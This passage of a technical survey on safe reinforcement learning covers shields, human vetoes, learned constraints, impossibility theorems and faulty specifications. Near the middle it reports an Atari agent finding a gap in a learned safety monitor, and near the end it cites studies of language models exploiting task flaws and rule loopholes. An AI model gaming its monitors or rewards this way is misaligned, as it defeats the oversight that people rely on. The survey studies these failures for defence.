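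SafeAdapt covers all networks in the box at once by passing ranges, instead of single numbers, through each layer. For example, multiplying an input of 2 by a weight between 0.75 and 0.85 gives a result between 1.5 and 1.7. The final ranges contain every possible output, so they give a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. The method enlarges the box as far as this limit allows. During training on the new task, it resets any weight that leaves its range to the nearest permitted value. If the range ends at 0.85 and an update raises the weight to 0.9, the method resets it to 0.85.

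Under the certificate, the agent's most probable action is therefore safe in every state of the old task after any number of updates. Since every listed state has a safe action, an agent that follows its most probable action never causes harm there and needs no shield. The proof does not use the transition probabilities, but it relies on the labels being correct.

The certificate does not cover the new task. If the new lake has a hole where the old one had ice, the agent may walk into it. The certificate also does not cover training, when the learner, PPO, samples actions at random and can pick improbable ones.

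Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two FrozenLake maps with different holes. The averages below come from ten runs. EWC, a competing method, discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task but does not prevent them.

| Training on the new map | Old map: dangerous states with a safe choice | Old map: safe runs | Old map: reward | New map: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
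| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Without a restriction, wrong choices in 12% of the dangerous states made nine out of ten runs unsafe, because the errors lay on the agent's path. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, all methods had only safe runs on the old task, although the two methods other than SafeAdapt chose unsafe actions in 7% of the dangerous states. On lakes of up to 8 by 8 cells, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old map and lost a little reward on the new one. Larger problems may leave less room to learn, because the ranges widen and become less informative as they pass through a larger network, which shrinks the certified box.

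### Vetoes by a person who watches

A person watching the agent can judge cases as they arise. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the person blocks each catastrophic action when the agent proposes it, and a program stores the block in a table. After the agent has proposed every catastrophic action at least once, the person can stop watching.

For the full-sized cart from the earlier sections, a person would have to veto all 165 state-action pairs that lead out of the recoverable states. The learner that had only a damage signal needed the same number of crashes. But the person must recognise the danger early, because vetoing only the moves that hit the wall would be too late to prevent a crash.

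A table doesn't work for camera images, because the same image rarely comes up twice. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network to imitate a person's vetoes. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down Atari game and blocked catastrophic actions. Each block also penalised the agent. The network, called the Blocker, then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. They set its threshold low to avoid missing catastrophes, accepting that it would block some harmless actions.

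| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

In Road Runner, the agent still died 100 times per million frames. This game is harder because dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second, so it had a reason to look for gaps in the Blocker. With an earlier version of the Blocker, deaths were rare until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Twenty minutes of correcting labels, followed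 by retraining the Blocker, cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues chose all three catastrophes to be avoidable at the last moment, so that the person would need no skill at the game. The results are therefore less relevant to tasks like the cart's, where the last chance to act comes well before the crash.

They also tested whether the agent could do without the Blocker. In one version, a person first blocked all catastrophes, and afterwards the agent was penalised for them but no longer blocked. It continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game. When the researchers stopped its learning and made it always choose its most probable action, it no longer attempted catastrophes. They conclude that the agent forgets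 how bad catastrophes are when it has not been penalised for a while. Leaving the Blocker on prevents the resulting harm. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one trained to enter the forbidden zone.

The main obstacle was the person's time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoids the zone attempts a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days without a break. The safer the agent becomes, the longer a person has to wait for the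 examples that would make the Blocker reliable.

In Space Invaders this happened within hours. After the person had blocked it a few times, the agent stayed to the left of the barriers, where it could not shoot them, so the person had no chance to label shots at the other barriers. Waiting for the agent to move would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers solved the problem by starting some games with the agent further to the right. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge.

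### Human intervention on real robots

Robot learning has since become much more efficient. With HIL-SERL, a method from 2025, a person takes control of a robot arm whenever it goes wrong, and the agent learns from both the person's corrections and its own attempts. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of these corrections. Its system chooses between the learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program of movements designed for the task. It learns which choice leads to the most reward after subtracting a penalty for using help. It also occasionally forces the learned policy to act alone, because any improvement would be hidden if the agent always received help.

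They compared four methods on five tasks with a real arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL, which recovers by using one demonstration | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene, with a recovery policy learned in advance | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

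Automatic helpers controlled another 55% of the training steps, so the robot did not become independent to the same degree. In separate tests on two tasks, the agent never succeeded without the task-specific program. Some of the human effort therefore goes into preparing the helpers instead of steering the arm.

Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety override and report that people used it mainly early in training, when the agent could still enter unsafe states. The 0.8% figure counts the steps that a person controlled but not the time spent watching, which the override also requires. A person can now supervise all of training because each task took only 29 to 131 minutes, whereas the estimate for Montezuma's Revenge assumed 100 million frames. The results measure task success and do not show how many dangerous situations occurred or how many of them the person caught in time.

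Methods also differ in how the agent learns from interventions. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections as demonstrations, which works best if the person performs the task well. According to Lin and colleagues, the earlier method RLIF instead treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person only has to notice that something is wrong, not know how best to fix it.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

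An expert may also demonstrate the task safely and let the agent infer which constraints the expert followed. This is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour.

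Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 6 steps through a corridor of five cells, or in 10 steps by a detour. Each step costs 1, and the expert takes the detour three times. A common assumption is that the expert chooses among permitted routes with probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$. If nothing were forbidden, the probability of the detour would be

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-6}+e^{-10}} \approx 0.018,$$

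and the chance of seeing it three times in a row would be about six in a million. If the corridor is impassable, the chance is 1. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence that something in the corridor is forbidden, but they do not identify the forbidden cell. Forbidding only the first cell, only the fourth, or all five explains the data equally well.

The smallest explanation forbids only one cell, which may be the wrong cell. A robot that later enters the corridor through a side door could then drive into the cell the expert was avoiding. The most cautious explanation forbids every cell the expert never visited, including harmless ones, which is close to what Safe-Support Q-Learning does. Demonstrations provide even less information about rooms far from both routes, because the expert had no reason to go there whether or not they were forbidden.

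If the rewards are unknown, the expert may be avoiding the corridor out of dislike, as if it carried an extra penalty of 5, rather than because of a constraint. The detour adds a penalty of only 4, so an expert who picks the best route takes it in either case. The difference matters if the task becomes urgent and the penalty for each step rises to 3. The detour then adds 12, so an agent that has learned the dislike will use the corridor, while one that has learned the prohibition will still avoid it.

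More demonstrations do not always remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a learner that knows the expert's behaviour exactly. Without constraints and under a standard assumption about how experts choose, this learner can determine the rewards up to changes that leave the best policy the same. The paper proves that it can no longer do so when a safety limit affects the expert's behaviour, because part of what looks like a reward may be the effect of the limit.

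Safe demonstrations can even produce an agent that is more dangerous than the expert. In an example from *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), the expert crosses an 8-by-8 grid in which one move in five goes in a random direction. The expert enters an unsafe area in 24.6% of runs, but the agent learns from 10,000 runs that all avoid it, so these runs must have been selected. The agent infers from them that the goal is valuable, but it hardly distinguishes the unsafe cells from their neighbours. Its policy enters the unsafe area with probability 82.6%.

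Zhou and Li correct this by supplying the missing negative examples. The user labels the unsafe cells, and a verification program finds paths by which the learned policy reaches them. The agent then looks for rewards that separate the expert's behaviour from those paths. The probability of entering the unsafe area fell to 19.0% when the limit on it was 20%, and to 4.2% when the limit was 5%. The verification program needs the transition probabilities, so the method is not model-free.

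Another response is to keep every reward function consistent with the expert's demonstrations and choose the policy with the best worst-case reward. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* with two routes and two possible reward functions. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one function and 70 under the other. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If the expert's choice may be up to 25 points below the best one, both functions are consistent with the demonstration. The agent therefore takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. This protects it against misreading the expert's rewards, provided that the true reward function is among those it considers.

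Newer methods infer unknown constraints from safe data. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine known rewards with an estimate of each state's safety in a single Q-value. Their agent weighs caution against the reward of routes that may contain unsafe steps, so it does not treat the inferred constraints as absolute. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints, with a quadcopter and a swimming robot as examples.

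An agent can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the agent estimates where the constraints lie and how uncertain each part of the estimate is, then chooses start and goal positions for the next demonstration. In simulations and on hardware, this located the constraints more accurately than choosing positions at random. In the corridor example, the agent could ask the expert to travel from the second cell to the fourth. If the expert drives straight through, the second, third and fourth cells are permitted, so the forbidden cell must be the first or the fifth. A person watching the robot could identify the forbidden cell with a single veto, but only if the robot tried to enter it.

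## What can be guaranteed without a model

In the corridor example, a veto or a demonstration could show the robot which cell was forbidden. Without either, the robot can find out only by driving into it. No learning algorithm removes this difficulty, and a related difficulty affects the finished policy even when harm during training doesn't matter. Together, the two determine how much of a model-free agent's safety has to come from the expert.

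### Two untried actions

Suppose a hospital robot must go through one of two doors it has never opened. One leads to a ward and the other to a staircase, where the robot would fall. In hospital A the staircase is behind the left door, and in hospital B it is behind the right. The hospitals are otherwise identical, so the robot's experience so far would have been the same in both.

The robot's choice can depend only on its experience and on chance, so it picks the left door with the same probability $q$ in both hospitals. It falls with probability $q$ in A and $1-q$ in B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. More data from the rest of the building would not change this. With ten doors of which only one is safe, the robot falls with probability at least 0.9 in at least one of the ten possible hospitals.

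If the robot is allowed to stay where it is, it can avoid the fall by never opening a door, but then it never finds the ward. This strategy also requires knowing that standing still is safe, which it is in a corridor but not on a motorway.

The argument fails if one door has a label, because the label rules out one of the hospitals. It also fails if the robot can pick up a clue in time, such as a floor that starts to slope, and has some reason to connect slopes with staircases.

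### No sample size is large enough

Suppose now that the robot may fall as often as it likes during training, and only the policy it ends up with has to be safe. Learning theory has a standard for success in this setting, called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct" in Markov decision processes. The learner outputs its current best policy after every step. It is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-p$, no more than $N$ of these policies fall short of the best possible value by more than $\varepsilon$, where

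$$N = h\left(|S|,\,|A|,\,|\varphi|,\,\tfrac{1}{p},\,\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

and $|\varphi|$ is the size of the specification. The same function $h$ must work for every environment. The transition probabilities are not among its inputs, because the learner does not know them.

Some algorithms meet this standard for discounted rewards. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can meet it for safety specifications, where a policy's value is the probability that a run stays safe forever.

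Their proof uses two environments that differ only in a rare event. A robot starts in room 1 and can either stay there or move to room 2, which it can never leave. In environment X, room 1 is safe, but each step in room 2 causes harm with a small probability $\delta$. In environment Y, room 2 is safe and room 1 carries this risk. A robot that stays in the unsafe room forever is certain to come to harm eventually, however small $\delta$ is. The argument that follows assumes $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2.

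1. No policy is good in both environments. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in X must stay in room 1 for ever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ as long as nothing goes wrong. In Y, the same policy leads to harm with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. Suppose a learner is PAC-MDP with some bound $N$ for $p = 0.1$. Choose $\delta$ so small that the fault has at least a 90% chance of not showing during the first $2N+1$ steps. In that case the learner's experience is exactly what it would be in a building with no fault at all.
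3. In X, the learner must keep its promise with probability at least 0.9, which means that most of its first $2N+1$ policies are good for X. The fault stays hidden with probability at least 0.9, so both happen together with probability at least 0.8. In the building with no fault, the learner therefore outputs mostly policies that are good for X with probability at least 0.8.
4. By the same reasoning about Y, it outputs mostly policies that are good for Y with probability at least 0.8. Both cannot happen in the same run, since no policy is good for both, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 1. But they add up to at least 1.6, so no such learner exists.

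For example, a fault with $\delta = 0.00005$ is rare enough to make a learner with $N = 1{,}000$ fail. A long enough trial would reveal the fault for any particular $\delta$, but PAC-MDP requires the number of samples to be fixed before $\delta$ is known.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a small change in the transition probabilities changes their value only slightly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 for harm, staying in the faulty room has an expected discounted cost of about 0.005, compared with 0 in the safe room. A learner that confuses the rooms loses almost nothing by this measure, but its probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0.

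Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, reached a more general result independently. They show that a learner can meet a PAC standard for a formula in linear temporal logic only if some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Never enter the staircase" fails this test, and "stay out of the staircase for 100 steps" passes. They also calculate a minimum number of samples. If the event that distinguishes two environments has probability $p$ per step and the learner may fail with probability at most $\delta$, it needs at least

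$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 161 samples when $p$ is 0.01 and about 161,000 when $p$ is 0.00001. It applies even to a learner that can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran existing algorithms on tasks of this kind, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The rarer the event, the more samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy. A user who doesn't know $p$ therefore cannot tell when to stop training.

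Neither theorem rules out successful learning. A learner that keeps testing both rooms will eventually see the fault, just as the learner with a damage signal eventually marks every unsafe action. But no stopping time is right for every environment.

### A thousand clean trials

The same problem affects anyone who tests an action by trying it. Suppose an agent takes an action 1,000 times in the same state and nothing goes wrong. The 95% upper limit on the probability of harm is the value of $p$ that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

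$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.003.$$

If the risk really is 0.3% per step and the agent takes the action another 1,000 times, the chance of harm at least once is 95%. The record is also consistent with a true risk of zero.

To be 95% confident that the risk over the next 1,000 steps is below 1%, the agent would need about 300,000 clean trials. The full-sized cart has 3,333 state-action pairs, so 1,000 clean trials of each would take 3.3 million steps. If the 95% confidence must cover all the pairs together, the upper limit on each pair's risk rises to about 1.1%.

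An engineer who tests a hand-written rule has the same problem. A single crash after a permitted action disproves the rule, but the engineer can't prove it correct by adding more runs without a crash.

### What the expert's rule adds

The earlier proof that a sound and closed specification prevents every violation is compatible with both impossibility results because it assumes that the specification is right. If the expert's specification is sound and permits the robot to stay in room 1 forever, room 1 has no fault. This assumption rules out environment Y without any samples.

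Under a fixed shield, the agent faces an ordinary decision process with fewer actions, so PAC-MDP algorithms for discounted rewards apply. With these algorithms, the agent can learn a nearly optimal permitted policy from a number of samples that can be calculated in advance, but it can't establish in the same way that the permitted actions are safe.

If no expert can write such a specification, other assumptions can restore some of the guarantees. These assumptions differ in how likely anyone is to know that they hold.

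### A finite horizon

The simplest change is to ask for safety over a limited time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs that agree for the first $H$ steps differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. Safety for 1,000 steps meets this condition with $H = 1{,}000$. A discounted cost for the first violation also meets it, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation after step 459 counts for less than 0.01. Safety for ever does not meet it, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one of them crashes.

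A shield has to look far enough ahead to include the harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a task in which the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk at each step. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the final policy ended in harm in 40.1% of runs, the same rate as without a shield. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, the rate was zero.

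A longer horizon can also reduce reward. In another task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. Raising the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### A known minimum probability

The impossibility proof relies on making the fault as rare as necessary. If every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, the fault cannot be rarer than that. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, a possible harmful outcome has less than a 5% chance of not appearing in 299 trials, so 299 clean trials rule it out with 95% confidence. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, ruling it out takes 2,995 clean trials.

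*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the assumption slightly differently. It calculates a lower bound on the probability of each outcome the learner has seen. If these bounds add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, any unseen outcome would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, which the assumption rules out.

A limit on time can replace the limit on probability. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume that the user knows the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Under any policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. $T$ is long enough that, for every such policy, the run visits each state in that group twice within $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A run of this length then shows which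 states the run will keep revisiting.

Given $T$, the algorithm finds, with high probability, a policy within $6\varepsilon$ of the best, using a number of samples polynomial in the problem size and $T$. But until it has tried an action often enough, it treats the action as certain to succeed, so it explores the actions whose risks are unknown. The guarantee covers only the policy it returns. The algorithm also builds a model of the environment from its samples, so it is not model-free.

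Someone who knows only $p_{\min}$ can calculate an upper limit on $T$:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}.$$

For ten states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 600 billion steps. It shows that a minimum probability is enough in principle, but it is not a practical guide to how long to train.

Knowing $p_{\min}$ is a demanding requirement. An engineer may know that a brake can fail but not whether it fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million. If the assumed minimum is too high, the learner will classify a dangerous action as safe.

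### A simulator the agent can query

An agent can also test actions in a simulator before taking them in reality. Zhao, He and Liu do this with mobile robots in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield has no equations of motion, but it uses a simulator to predict where a proposed action would lead. They call this model-free, although a simulator that makes such predictions is an environment model.

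The shield gives each state a danger score that rises as an obstacle gets closer and as the robot approaches it faster. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min} - d + k\,v,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, $v$ the speed of approach and $\sigma$ a safety margin. The robot may take an action only if the score afterwards is at most zero or, when the score is already positive, no higher than before. If the proposed action fails this test, the shield searches outwards from it in several directions, doubling its steps until it crosses into permitted actions and then halving them to locate the boundary. It picks the closest permitted action it finds.

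Such an action must always exist, and whether it does depends on $k$. The design rule in the paper reduces here to $k \ge v_{\max}/B$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed of approach and $B$ the strongest braking. For a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s and brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, $k$ must be at least 2. At full speed, the robot then has to start braking 4 metres plus the margin before it reaches the smallest distance allowed, although it could stop in 2 metres. Like the expert who wrote the cart's rule, the engineer who chooses $k$ needs some knowledge of the system, in this case the top speed and the strength of the brakes.

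Zhao and colleagues prove that a robot never collides if it starts with a low enough score. They assume that each action has only one possible outcome, that the robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate within known limits, that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, and that the time between decisions shrinks towards zero. In their simulated tasks, the shielded agents had no violations and earned about 95% as much reward as existing safe methods. Two of those methods had violations even when their cost limit was set to zero.

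The assumption that each action has one outcome is essential because it lets a single query settle whether an action is safe. If outcomes are random, the shield may need hundreds of thousands of queries to detect a rare failure, and the limit that Yang, Littman and Carbin proved applies to queries as well. A simulator makes clean trials easy to run and harmless, but they still can't show that a rare accident is impossible, and their results are reliable only to the extent that the simulator matches reality.

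### Smooth dynamics and short delays

A robot that notices the floor sloping can turn back before it falls. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, work out when this kind of warning is enough. They consider systems of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes, $f$ is what the system does by itself and $g$ is the effect of the control $u$. Nobody knows $f$, but it changes continuously from place to place.

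When a boat is at the edge of the safe zone around a quay, in an unknown current, a controller that has only the boat's present position cannot guarantee safety. This is true even if the engine's effect is known exactly, because whatever the engine setting, the current might be stronger. Ray and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that a history of any length greater than zero is enough, given some knowledge of $g$.

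Suppose the engine is off and the boat has just been drifting towards the quay at 0.3 m/s. The drift must come from the current, and because the current changes continuously, it will be almost the same a moment later. If each unit of reverse thrust is known to change the boat's velocity by between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, four units will move the boat away from the quay at 0.1 m/s or more.

This works only because thrust changes the boat's velocity immediately. The theorem requires controls that can push the state in any direction, as hard as necessary, so in effect the system has no irrecoverable states. The cart does not meet this requirement because its brakes act on its speed, and it keeps approaching the wall while it slows. A real boat does not meet it either, because it has momentum. In a simulated steering task that did satisfy the assumptions, the method trained an agent without violations,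 while two standard algorithms had some.

When irrecoverable states do exist, it helps to know how quickly they lead to harm. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every irrecoverable state ends in harm within $H$ steps and that each action has one outcome. The agent earns 1 for every safe step, and the run ends at the first violation. The best possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ from a recoverable state and at most $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ from an irrecoverable one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, these are 100 and 9.6, so a learned value function can separate the two kinds of state even if it is wrong by up to 45 everywhere.

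The conditions for a valid safety boundary are hard to meet everywhere. In a CartPole test, an ordinary network balanced the pole for an average of 493 steps out of 500, but met the conditions in only 48% of the states checked. A more carefully designed network met them in 75%. The agent had rarely visited the states where the conditions failed, so its good score was no evidence about them. The agent also has to experience violations to learn the values, so a small $H$ does not prevent harm during training.

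### Partial and learned models

An expert who cannot describe the whole environment may still be able to model the part that affects safety. In *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021), the expert might model how a robot arm heats up when it moves, but leave out the locations of the objects it has to fetch. The agent learns the rest. Before each run, it uses the partial model to calculate the expected cost of its next policy, and it considers only policies within the limit. If the partial model is correct, the expected cost stays within the limit from the first run.

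The method guarantees less than the title suggests, because the limit applies only to the average cost. With a limit of 0.1, one run in ten can still incur a cost of 1, which is acceptable if the cost represents wear on a motor but not if it represents a fall down a staircase.

If not even a partial model is available, the learner can estimate a model and allow for its errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calculates a range for each transition probability and uses a shield that permits only behaviour that meets the risk limit for every combination of values in those ranges. The ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and when they do, every policy the shield allows meets the limit during and after training.

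The guarantee applies only after data collection. In the experiments, the learner drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state from a simulator, including the dangerous actions. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The method can use a list of the possible transitions instead of a minimum probability.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires no earlier data. The user specifies which transitions are possible, and the learner estimates their probabilities during training, updating the shield every 1,000 runs. The agent takes a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it, because a shield that blocked every unfamiliar action could stop the agent from collecting the data it needs. As a result, the method has no hard safety guarantee during training.

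In the gravity task, 99.2% of runs under the final policy were unsafe without a shield, compared with 3.9% with the standard adaptive shield. A version that estimates probabilities with formal confidence limits had no unsafe runs, but its agent earned an average reward of $-2.6$, compared with 8.3 for the standard version. In an aircraft task, where another plane moves at random, the standard shield did not help, as 8.3% of runs were unsafe with it and 7.3% without it.

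### The strongest guarantee for each kind of specification

The table assumes that whatever the expert supplies is correct and that any shield or supervisor acts at every step.

| What the expert supplies | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A sound and closed set of permitted actions | No violations | No violations while the shield stays on |
| An incomplete list of forbidden actions | The agent never executes a listed action, but other actions may cause harm | The same, while the shield stays on |
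| Rules with probabilities | The next action is at least as likely to be safe as without the shield, with no limit on the risk of a whole run | The same, while the shield stays on |
| Labels for unsafe states only | With a finite table of states, a finite expected number of unsafe actions; with a neural critic, limits that depend on its unknown error | With a table, the learner eventually marks every unsafe action, but nobody can tell when; with a critic, as during training |
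| Labels for unsafe states, a minimum probability or the possible transitions, and enough earlier data | The risk of a run stays within a chosen limit, with high confidence | The same, while the shield stays on |
| A model of the dynamics that matter for safety | No violations if the agent starts in a recoverable state; otherwise a limit on risk or expected cost where one is achievable | The same, while the agent stays within the limits computed from the model |
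| An approved policy that chooses every training action | No violations if the approved policy can never cause harm | None, unless the final policy uses only actions that the approved policy uses |
| Labels for every unsafe action in an old task, and a policy that is safe there | None, because the learner samples actions at random | The most probable action is always safe in the old task, with no guarantee for the new one |
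| Vetoes by a person | No violations if the person stops every action that leads out of the recoverable states | The same while the person or a complete table of vetoes remains; none for a network that imitates the person |
| Safe demonstrations | None | None, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations |

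## Incomplete and mistaken specifications

Every guarantee in the table above depends on the expert being right, and experts make mistakes.

### Four faults

A specification can permit a harmful action. At speed 3, the cart may coast only if it is at least 6 from the wall. If the expert writes 5 by mistake, the shield lets the cart coast from a distance of 5, and it crashes. Leaving something out of a list of forbidden actions has the same effect, because the agent may do anything not on the list. The CartPole rule that ignored the cart's position had this fault.

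A specification can also forbid a harmless action. If the expert writes 8 instead of 6, the cart has to brake at distances of 6 and 7, where it could safely have coasted. Leaving a safe action off a list of permitted actions has the same effect, so an expert who expects to forget something can make omissions less dangerous by listing permitted actions rather than forbidden ones. Usually the agent only loses time or reward when a harmless action is forbidden. But the ban causes harm if that action is the only way out of danger, as when a rule against crossing a solid line keeps a car in the path of a lorry.

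The specification may permit no action in some states. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The expert assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the pump breaks a rule whether it runs or not. The cart with the wrong threshold has a similar problem. After coasting from a distance of 5, it is 2 from the wall, where even braking requires 3.

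Finally, a correct rule may lead to an unsafe action if the agent's information is wrong. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing to the left of the centre line, but its camera system places it to the right. The rule for the right-hand side then makes it steer left, towards the edge.

### How learning finds a wrongly permitted action

Suppose a specification permits 100 actions in some state. Ninety-nine are safe and earn 1 point, and one is a dangerous shortcut that earns 1.2. An agent that chooses at random takes the shortcut 1% of the time. A Q-learning agent that has tried every action, and now explores in 10% of its steps, takes it about 90% of the time.

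An agent will keep choosing a wrongly permitted dangerous action only under two conditions. First, the harm must not reduce the agent's reward by much. Otherwise the agent learns to avoid the action after some accidents, as Politowicz and colleagues expected of theirs. Second, the action must earn unusually high reward. If danger and reward were unrelated, one wrongly permitted action among 100 would have the highest reward only 1% of the time. But experts mostly write rules against actions that would otherwise earn high reward, such as speeding, so the dangerous actions their rules miss are likely to earn high reward too.

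Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, calculate how quickly this effect can grow. In their setting, a language model generates $N$ answers, a learned filter removes those it classifies as unsafe, and the procedure returns the remaining answer with the highest score. Suppose 1% of all generated answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The procedure returns one of them whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

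$$1 - (1-0.01)^N.$$

If 1% of generated answers are unsafe and pass the filter, the probability that at least one such answer appears is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. A random choice among the answers that pass would be unsafe only about 1% of the time, if the filter passes almost everything and makes no other mistakes. With a better filter that lowers the share to 0.1%, the probability still reaches 95% at about 3,000 answers. The filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety. However, if the best safe answers score higher than every unsafe one that passes, generating more answers makes an unsafe choice less likely.

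In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that unsafe choices became more common as $N$ grew, mainly because an unsafe answer more often outscored every safe one. Their theorems cover a single choice among complete answers or complete runs of a fixed policy, but not an agent that changes its policy as it learns. Such an agent also searches for high reward among whatever a filter lets through, though.

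The damage stays limited if the final choice cannot depart far from a random choice among the answers that pass. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of those answers. Let $C$ measure the departure, with $C=1$ for a random choice among all of them and $C=2$ for a random choice among half of them. The probability of an unsafe result is then at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $C = 2$, this is 11%, however many answers the model generates. Safe-Support Q-Learning's penalty for departing from the approved policy works similarly. Neither method corrects the underlying mistakes.

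Reinforcement learning provides less direct evidence. In one case, the Road Runner agent found a gap in the Blocker. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls this suggestive because the comparison covers only one family of models. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested models in rule systems with loopholes and varied the penalties from zero to 20 times their normal size. The models kept searching for loopholes as long as the rules left some reward available. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects many cases of this kind and concludes that ordinary constraints become less dependable as optimisers become more capable.

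### Correct rules and misread states

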